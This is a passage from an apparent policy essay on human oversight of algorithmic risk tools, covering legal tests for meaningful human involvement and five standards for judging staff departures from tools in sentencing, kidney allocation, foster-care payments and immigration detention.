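Under the UK test, designing the system or merely entering its data does not count as human involvement in the decision. The rule on data entry could overlook the people who make the decision. At the Wisconsin foster-care agency, caseworkers controlled payments by raising children's scores, but the test would apparently treat the software as having decided alone.

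The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

### Why the rate of agreement is a poor test

According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the UK Information Commissioner's Office had earlier advised organizations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The law might treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

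The second half of that condition is important, because agreement alone reveals little. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Overrides 40 cases at random | 2 | 38 | 91.4% |
| Overrides 40 cases, all of them errors | 40 | 0 | 99% |

An auditor who looked only at agreement rates could not tell the second reviewer from the third. The auditor would be most suspicious of the first reviewer, even though the first does less harm than the second. An organization that set a minimum number of overrides to satisfy the law would encourage staff to behave like the second reviewer.

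### Formal and real latitude

A person has *formal latitude* if the rules allow a different decision from the one the tool indicates, and *real latitude* if they have enough information, time, skill and security to make that decision. US immigration officers kept their formal authority to release people after their agency removed "release" from its software's recommendations, but they rarely used it. The Wisconsin caseworkers, by contrast, had no formal latitude over payments but a good deal of real latitude.

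The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights highlighted this difference in a September 2026 report. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission to act on that view and the practical means to do so in the time available.

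Independence may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, since a reviewer who has seen a score cannot forget it. Having the reviewer make a preliminary decision before seeing the score would help, and Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with algorithms. But the child-protection teams in Douglas County, who saw the score only after a first decision, mostly explained away scores that conflicted with it. Protecting a reviewer's independence can therefore make the tool less useful.

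The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticizes large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. It calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

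Employers seem to fall short of even the existing rules. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator has also warned that employers appear to have fewer safeguards in recruitment than they need, as quoted in an article on the legal website Chambers.

### A duty to inquire and a duty to design for oversight

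British public officials also have a duty of inquiry, whether or not they use software. It is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over the council's schools. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Officials have considerable freedom to decide how much to inquire, and courts step in only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient.

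This *Tameside* duty could matter a lot for risk scores, because a score often predicts something narrower than what the official has to decide. If the legal question is whether a child is in danger, an official who treated a prediction of court-ordered removal as the answer might be asking the wrong question. An official who never learned that the score leaves out the latest allegation might not have inquired enough. A decision can therefore breach the duty even when the official was meaningfully involved and Article 22C doesn't apply. But the duty binds only public bodies, and someone usually has to go to court to enforce it.

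Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires those who build high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, public benefits and courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Crick's summary, overseers should be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias, and should be able to disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for these kinds of tools.

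Being aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system.

### Human review as an exemption in the United States

US federal policy gives agencies a different reason to point to a human reviewer. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, but a system counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

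In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used that definition. The memorandum presumed several DHS tools to be high-impact, but the department classified them as not high-impact because staff did not rely fully on their output. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, considers this a loophole.

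One example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. The department argues that the tower "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents have almost no discretion until they arrive, when they can see whether the alert was false. No one reviews what the tower fails to flag.

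When the detention software used by the department's own immigration officers stopped recommending releases, releases fell, although officers still made the decisions. This also casts doubt on the idea that the output is unimportant when a human decides. "Not fully relied on" is a much weaker claim than "not a principal basis", and an agency could test the stronger claim by comparing decisions made with and without the tool.

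### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to recognize when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do.

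Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations is a common remedy, but it can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green finds it ironic that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

A later experiment, *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), supports this view. In it, 292 online participants made predictions with advice from an algorithm or another person, and only some could adjust the recommendation. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, which is when intervention would have helped most. Perhaps the cases that were hard for the algorithm were hard for them too. Being able to adjust the recommendation made people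 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but it also made the resulting decisions less accurate.

Green also objects that oversight lends legitimacy to tools that agencies should not be using. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court could answer that a score may influence a sentence without determining it, but it would then need to show that judges can limit that influence, and Green doubts that they can.

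Oversight can also direct blame at the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and the vendors blamed the system's users. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

This seems to conflict with Albright's account of Kentucky, where a recommendation protected judges from blame. The difference may lie in who made the recommendation and how openly. Kentucky's legislature publicly told judges to be lenient, so a judge could point to the law, while a detective who trusts a bad match has no similar public instruction to point to.

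### Justifying the tool and its oversight in advance

Green proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before they adopt either. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool. For the rest, the proper role of the algorithm would depend on how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the tool is for that purpose:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
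| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly people, with the tool only if research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only if research shows a benefit |

Virginia's sentencing tool probably belongs in the top right. Judges have to weigh blame as well as risk, and the tool predicts reoffending only a little better than chance. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city is harder to place, because judges there are legally supposed to consider only risk, but some critics consider any pretrial risk tool unjust.

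The agency would then publish its justification and submit it to the public or an elected body for approval. Green models this process on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. The proposed process would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame frontline staff later.

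### What the agency would have to show

Some workers do catch errors. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many faulty scores, and later evidence includes other examples, such as the judge in Dane County who made fewer mistakes than the tool. A worker who predicts less well than a tool overall can still correct it using information the tool lacks, such as a caller's report of a new injury, so asking staff to check a better predictor is less ironic than it seems.

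These examples weaken the claim that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms. But most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had both the authority to override and extra information, and their overrides still did harm. An agency therefore needs evidence before it assumes that its own staff will do as well as the people in the successful cases.

Green proposes that agencies first run laboratory experiments on laypeople, then experiments on practitioners, and adopt the tool only if the results suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it. Agencies would then keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because behavior can change over time, as it did among Kentucky's judges and the radiologists who used an AI for pulmonary embolism.

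An agency could directly test whether staff catch errors by giving them past cases in which it had altered some of the tool's recommendations. Suppose it alters 40 of 200 recommendations, and a worker overrides 30, including 24 of the altered ones. The worker has caught 60 percent of the planted errors, and 80 percent of the overrides were justified. This test would show whether staff notice faults in the software, but the agency would need real outcomes to learn whether they can spot the cases that the tool gets wrong when it is working properly.

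Laboratory evidence is also a weak guide to daily work, where staff face heavy caseloads and possible blame. A limited randomized trial, like the ones in Dane County and Colorado, gives better evidence. It should measure the outcome the agency cares about, because intermediate measures can mislead. In Kenya, clinicians with a language model wrote better treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better.

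Green's burden of proof is heavier for new tools than for existing practice. If the evidence for a tool is insufficient, people continue to decide alone, even if nobody has tested how well they decide. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, since agencies can pursue other reforms. But an agency that neither adopts the tool nor pursues other reforms will leave its existing errors in place, so it should also report in its justification how accurate and consistent its staff are without the tool.

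## Standards for judging an adaptation

The law can settle whether a person was entitled to depart from a tool, but people are often entitled to make bad decisions. To say whether a departure was a good one takes a further standard, and people who disagree about a case are often applying different ones. Most of the arguments rest on one of these five:

- accuracy: the departure predicts the tool's target better than the tool does
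- fidelity: it serves the purpose of those with authority to adopt the tool
- overall good: it leaves the people affected better off, taken together
- equal treatment: it treats like cases alike
- legitimacy: it is within the person's authority, openly recorded, supported by reasons and open to review

Four adaptations show how much these standards differ. Virginia judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than older ones with the same risk score. Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) skipped patients on the ranked list for a kidney. Caseworkers in Wisconsin raised foster children's scores to get foster parents a higher payment. US immigration officers kept following their risk tool after their agency removed "release" from the tool's recommendations. Their compliance also counts as an adaptation. They could still order a release, but did so about half as often as before.

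Conflict between reasonable standards is normal in front-line public work. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) draws on Zacka's eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States. On Zacka's first morning, the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments, and a man with two children shouted when he heard. Zacka felt urges to drop everything and help, to put the man in his place, and to move on to the next person. The public expects front-line staff to be efficient, fair, responsive to each person's needs and respectful, all at once. Zacka argues that rules written in advance can settle only some of the conflicts among these demands.

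### Accuracy on the tool's own target

Accuracy is the easiest of the five standards to check. It is also the hardest to evade, because the designers choose the target beforehand, and someone who predicts badly cannot excuse the error by claiming afterward to have had another aim. Without such a check, people could defend any mistake as "professional judgment".

A target can leave out what matters, or even count a success as a failure. In the college-advising study at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues used enrollment in the following term as one measure of success. They point out that some students leave for good reasons, such as moving to a college that suits them better. One adviser's notes describe a student who hoped to transfer to Georgia Tech. The adviser warned the student to find out which courses would count there. If that advice helped the student transfer, the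 transfer would count as a failure on the enrollment measure.

The Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants was a mistake by the standard of accuracy, because young people reoffend more often. The foster-care scores also fail this standard, because caseworkers recorded needs the child did not have. A score raised because staff expected a crisis may be an exception, since it was wrong about the past month but may have been right about the next one.

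Staff predicted that the next centers on the kidney list would refuse the kidney, and nobody knows how often they were right. The list itself contains no prediction that staff could improve on.

In the immigration case, no one learns what a detained person would have done if released. The tool's advice is also a poor benchmark, because it recommends detention for more than nine in ten people and so barely distinguishes among them.

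### Fidelity to the purpose of those in charge

Voters can remove a legislature but not a caseworker, which is the main reason to judge a departure from a tool by the purpose of whoever had the authority to adopt it. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) notes that political theorists who discuss officials' discretion usually treat it as a danger to democracy, which the philosopher Henry Richardson calls "bureaucratic domination". Officials with good motives can also pose this danger. Zacka describes a worry that officials will "go rogue" by putting their own principled view of the organization's mission above their superiors'.

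But a purpose can be vague, divided or bad. Zacka argues that many policies are still incomplete when they reach front-line staff, who have to finish them by deciding which aims come first. Legislators may want staff to do this. McCann, a legal scholar, argues that automated decisions can restrict discretion that the legislature expects officials to use. In such cases, an official who always follows the tool is not doing what the legislature intended.

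Virginia may be such a case. The state let judges reject a recommendation without giving a reason, so it presumably expected some rejections. It also had two aims, and leniency toward young defendants served one at the expense of the other.

Skipping patients on the kidney waiting list more clearly fails as an adaptation. The federal health department has ruled that organ procurement organizations may not skip patients to avoid wasting kidneys, even though the national transplant network also wants fewer kidneys to go unused.

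The foster-care scores also fail, because the state meant payments to depend on need. A program director at the agency approved of bending the tool to help people, but a local director has no authority to rewrite the state's payment rule, even though keeping children in stable homes is part of the agency's job.

The immigration officers do best by this standard. The executive order behind the 2017 change called for an end to "catch and release", as ABA Journal reports, and the officers' decisions moved in that direction. But according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, the tool was originally supposed to strongly discourage officers from detaining low-risk immigrants, and officers in the New York City area manipulated it to detain them anyway. Whether the same conduct counts as faithful can therefore depend on which government is in power. A new government is normally entitled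 to change a policy, so the later purpose probably counts, but a standard that shifts with the government gives only weak assurance that the conduct is right.

### The good of the people affected

Condemning a departure that left everyone better off would be strange. An adviser at Georgia State learned that a student had a health condition that made walking long distances difficult, and took care to keep the student's classes close together. The adviser would not have known to do this from the university's administrative data.

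Schechtman and colleagues call an action like this "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

1. It improves the student's outcome.
2. The adviser chose it because of something the algorithm could not see.
3. It helps more because of that fact than it would have helped otherwise.

An adviser who recommended nearby classrooms to every student would fail the second condition. If the classrooms helped all students equally, the advice would also fail the third. The definition is useful because it separates good judgment from generally good advice, which an organization could turn into a rule.

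The advising program raised Georgia State's graduation rate by 7 percent after six years. The advisers had about half the usual number of students, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from their discretion. None of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant gain, and several struggled to carry out the program.

The main objection to judging by results is that an official sees the person being helped but rarely sees who loses out. Zacka could have spent the morning on the man who shouted, but only by neglecting the people who were waiting quietly. Similarly, an inflated foster-care score may keep a child in a good home, while the child goes on using therapy places that other children need.

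For kidneys, the sum depends on how many would otherwise have gone unused. If that number is *x* in every 100 transplanted out of order, skipping produces *x* extra transplants and moves the other 100 − *x* kidneys from patients with a stronger claim to patients with a weaker one. Let *d* be the harm of one such move, as a fraction of the harm of losing a transplant altogether. Skipping does more good than harm if *x* is greater than *d*(100 − *x*), which means that

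*d* < *x* / (100 − *x*)

| Kidneys that would have gone unused (*x*) | Skipping does net good if a move is less than |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% as bad as a lost transplant |
| 20 | 25% as bad |
| 40 | 67% as bad |

Someone who thinks giving a kidney to the wrong patient is a tenth as bad as losing the kidney would disapprove of skipping in the first row and approve of it in the other two. No study has established *x*, and *d* is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the data.

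The Virginia judges' leniency involved the same kind of tradeoff. Young defendants spent less time locked up, and other people probably suffered somewhat more crime, but nobody has measured the benefit and the harm in common units.

The immigration officers probably did more harm than good. About one person in twenty was detained who would previously have been released, a certain and serious loss for that person. No one has measured how many missed hearings and crimes this prevented, but the benefit is likely to be small if officers had been releasing the people who seemed safest.

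### Equal treatment, and a test in college admissions

Two people in the same position should not get different outcomes because different staff handled their cases. Consistency is much of the appeal of using a tool, but a tool can be arbitrary too. Two models may be equally accurate on average and still give the same person different scores. If the decision then depends on which model the organization happened to install, like cases are treated differently. One argument for keeping a person in charge is that the person will keep such differences from affecting the decision.

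Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, based on how likely the applicant was to be admitted given past decisions. The score was meant to help officers decide where to direct their attention, and it did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

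Giving some applicants a deliberately worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant.

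The table covers the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed.

| | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-year model gave the higher score | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Two-year model gave the higher score | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Overall, seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement, although we would expect it to if officers were relying on the score.

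Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. That is a fair reading, but the data rule out only effects much above one percentage point. Since about 4 percent of these applicants get in, a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, and the choice of model would decide the outcome for roughly 150 people. The result is also an average, so officers drawn to high scores could have offset others who reacted against them.

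The experiment cannot show why the score made so little difference. Officers may have rightly given little weight to small differences between scores, or they may have mostly ignored the score. Admission rates did rise steadily with the displayed score, but they would have risen even if nobody had looked at it, because the models were built to predict such decisions. A score that comes with a recommendation, like those given to Kentucky's bail judges, might well have more influence.

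The experiment also doesn't show that the officers treated similar applicants alike. They kept one source of arbitrariness out of their decisions, but they may have added their own. The university could test this by giving the same applications to two officers and measuring how often they agree. In the study *'Just like I thought'*, police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own intuition. People who use advice that way will filter out some of a tool's errors but keep their own biases.

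### Deciding which cases are alike

The principle of equal treatment is hard to apply because someone has to decide which differences matter. Two of the Georgia State students wanted to avoid a math course. An adviser agreed that one should withdraw, because the student was struggling, wanted to give the course special attention and planned to take it in the summer. The other student said only that they needed a break from math, and the adviser urged them to take the course to avoid falling behind. The advice would look inconsistent if the record showed only the two requests.

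Uniform treatment also has a drawback. Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* that AI systems in public agencies often behave like indifferent front-line officials. An agency that relies on them may lose the variety of moral outlooks among its staff. Zacka thinks this variety is valuable because colleagues who see the job differently alert one another to considerations they might miss. Preserving this variety would make an agency more thoughtful, but at least in some cases it would also make treatment less equal, because more would depend on whether a client happened to get a strict or a sympathetic official.

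One test of whether a difference between defendants matters is whether the official could state it openly as a rule. A legislature could write that defendants under 23 deserve shorter sentences because they are less to blame, and many people would accept it. No one could defend a rule that gave Black defendants longer sentences than others at the same risk. Virginia's judges had the latitude to sentence in both ways. By this test, their leniency toward young defendants can count as equal treatment if they applied it evenly.

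Skipping kidney patients and inflating foster-care scores are poor adaptations because neither would be acceptable as a written rule. A patient's chance of being offered a kidney out of order depends partly on whether the organ procurement organization likes to call that patient's hospital, and a foster family's payment depends partly on how hard the foster parents bargain.

The immigration officers treated similar cases consistently because they treated nearly all cases the same way. Anyone who thinks a low-risk person with a steady job should be treated differently from a dangerous one will see this as a failure.

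### Legitimacy, and who has to give reasons

The case for legitimacy as a standard is that it protects people when no one is sure which decision is right. A person who loses out can learn why and object, and the organization can find out what its staff are doing. Schechtman and colleagues add that when an opaque algorithm is used with no person involved, students and advisers may be unable to contest a decision.

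*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which authority must be traceable to a human being and a decision is not fully legitimate if it closes off later challenge. It concludes that some decisions must always rest with a person, including those that involve fundamental rights, coercive power or irreversible consequences. Sentencing and immigration detention seem to qualify. The paper rejects the argument that a decision is human enough if people wrote the rules behind it.

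A properly authorized, well-documented decision can still be terrible. Writing about discretion in general, Zacka makes the related point that checks such as transparency and penalties for abuse are necessary but mainly rule out certain actions. Officials still have to choose among the many that remain.

Demands for reasons are also often one-sided, applying to officials who override a tool but not to those who follow it. HSToday reports that an inspector general reviewed a sample of 266 records in which immigration officers had released someone the tool recommended detaining. In 190 of them, or 71 percent, officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified the release. That is a failure of record-keeping, but an agency that demands reasons only for releases makes detention the easier choice and learns nothing about whether its detentions were justified. A legitimate process should also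 require reasons for following a tool, at least when doing so deprives someone of their liberty.

The officers had the formal authority to detain people, but the tool they relied on was hard to challenge. The agency had used it since 2012, and *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first paper to make its method public. Review has also been slow. Lawyers sued over detention in New York in 2020. Five years later, they told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the right to review did little for the people detained in the meantime.

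Virginia's judges also had clear authority. Their sentences were on record, but the judges often recorded no reason for rejecting a recommendation, because the state did not require one. The OPOs lacked authority under the health department's reading of the rules, and the patients they skipped usually did not know. The caseworkers did worst, because they had no authority over the payment, gave no reasons and disguised the departure as an accurate score.

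### Where the verdicts conflict

| | Leniency to young defendants | Skipped kidney patients | Foster-care scores | Immigration officers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Fails | No prediction by the tool to test | Fails, with exceptions | Unknown |
| Fidelity | Divided | Fails | Fails | Passes, for the 2017 purpose |
| Overall good | Unknown | Unknown | May help the child, costs others | Probably fails |
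| Equal treatment | Passes if youth lessens blame | Fails | Fails | Passes only by treating nearly everyone alike |
| Legitimacy | Clear authority, few reasons | Fails | Fails | Clear authority, little openness |

No column has the same verdict throughout. Adding up the passes and failures would be a mistake, because the foster-care scores fail most often but the immigration officers' conduct probably did more harm. The conflicts between verdicts are more informative than the totals because each one reveals an assumption behind a standard.

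### Accuracy needs an agreed aim

In Virginia, the judges' leniency fails the standard of accuracy but may meet the standard of equal treatment. These results don't conflict, because judges are allowed to weigh blame as well as risk. The poor accuracy is a drawback of the leniency, but it doesn't prove that the leniency was wrong.

College admissions has even less of an agreed aim. A selective college wants a class that meets several competing goals, so no outcome would prove that it should have admitted one applicant over another. The score in the experiment predicted what the college's own officers would have done in the past. An officer who disagrees with it is departing from precedent, which a better decision may require. Lee and colleagues measured whether the score swayed decisions partly because they could answer that question even when nobody could say which decisions were correct.

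### Fidelity depends on the purpose

The immigration officers meet the fidelity standard more clearly than anyone else in the table. This isn't reassuring, because if the policy was wrong, following it faithfully made things worse.

Zacka's account of good front-line work does not resolve this, because Zacka assumes that policies are at least "just-ish", meaning fair enough that staff have no cause to evade or disobey them. Zacka also concentrates on what a democratic state owes its citizens and leaves open what it owes other people. The account applies directly to the officers only if the 2017 policy was just enough. Otherwise, judging them requires a separate theory of when officials should refuse to carry out a policy.

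Zacka gives a reason to doubt the officers' most natural defense, that the tool recommended detention. Within hours of starting work, Zacka was telling clients, "I'm just doing my job." That afternoon, a case manager said to send through anyone without an appointment who seemed to need help. Zacka now had power over who got seen, and noticed that the same phrase could hide that power. An officer who cites the tool's recommendation is in a similar position, because the recommendation explains the decision but the officer could have made a different one.

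Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule releases after the change, which limited what an officer who disagreed with the policy could achieve alone. The officer could still write down why a particular person should be released and leave the supervisor responsible for any refusal. This would express disagreement without disobeying, and create a record that a court or an inspector could find.

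### Good results do not confer authority

Suppose every inflated foster-care score kept a child in a good home, and this outweighed all the harm to other children. The caseworkers would have been right to inflate the scores, but they would still have been spending the state's money on their own authority, and nobody else could have checked their judgment. A colleague who inflated scores to help a friend, or to stop a foster parent's complaints, would leave identical records. Because no one could tell the two apart, any permission for the first kind of inflation would have to cover the second as well.

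The kidney case is similar, but more is at stake. An OPO that saves many kidneys by skipping and one that saves hardly any can both say they were trying to prevent waste. If success were enough to give an OPO the authority to skip, each OPO would in practice decide for itself whether it had that authority.

The authority to make exceptions can be reassigned. A written exception for hard-to-place kidneys, or a separate way to request a higher foster payment, would turn a private habit into a public rule that others could test for accuracy, fairness and results. Requiring approval would prevent some good departures, because a kidney may deteriorate or a foster parent may back out before approval comes. For real emergencies, the rules could let staff act at once and explain themselves within hours rather than 30 days.

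Openness therefore comes before the other standards in practice, even for someone who cares only about results. People can criticize, defend and study the decisions of Virginia's judges because the sentences are recorded beside the scores. The foster children's true needs were not recorded anywhere, so no later study can recover them. Virginia could have learned still more with little effort by asking judges for one line of explanation, as Kentucky did for bail. An entry such as "age 19, less to blame" would have helped to distinguish a deliberate choice from a bad guess about risk.
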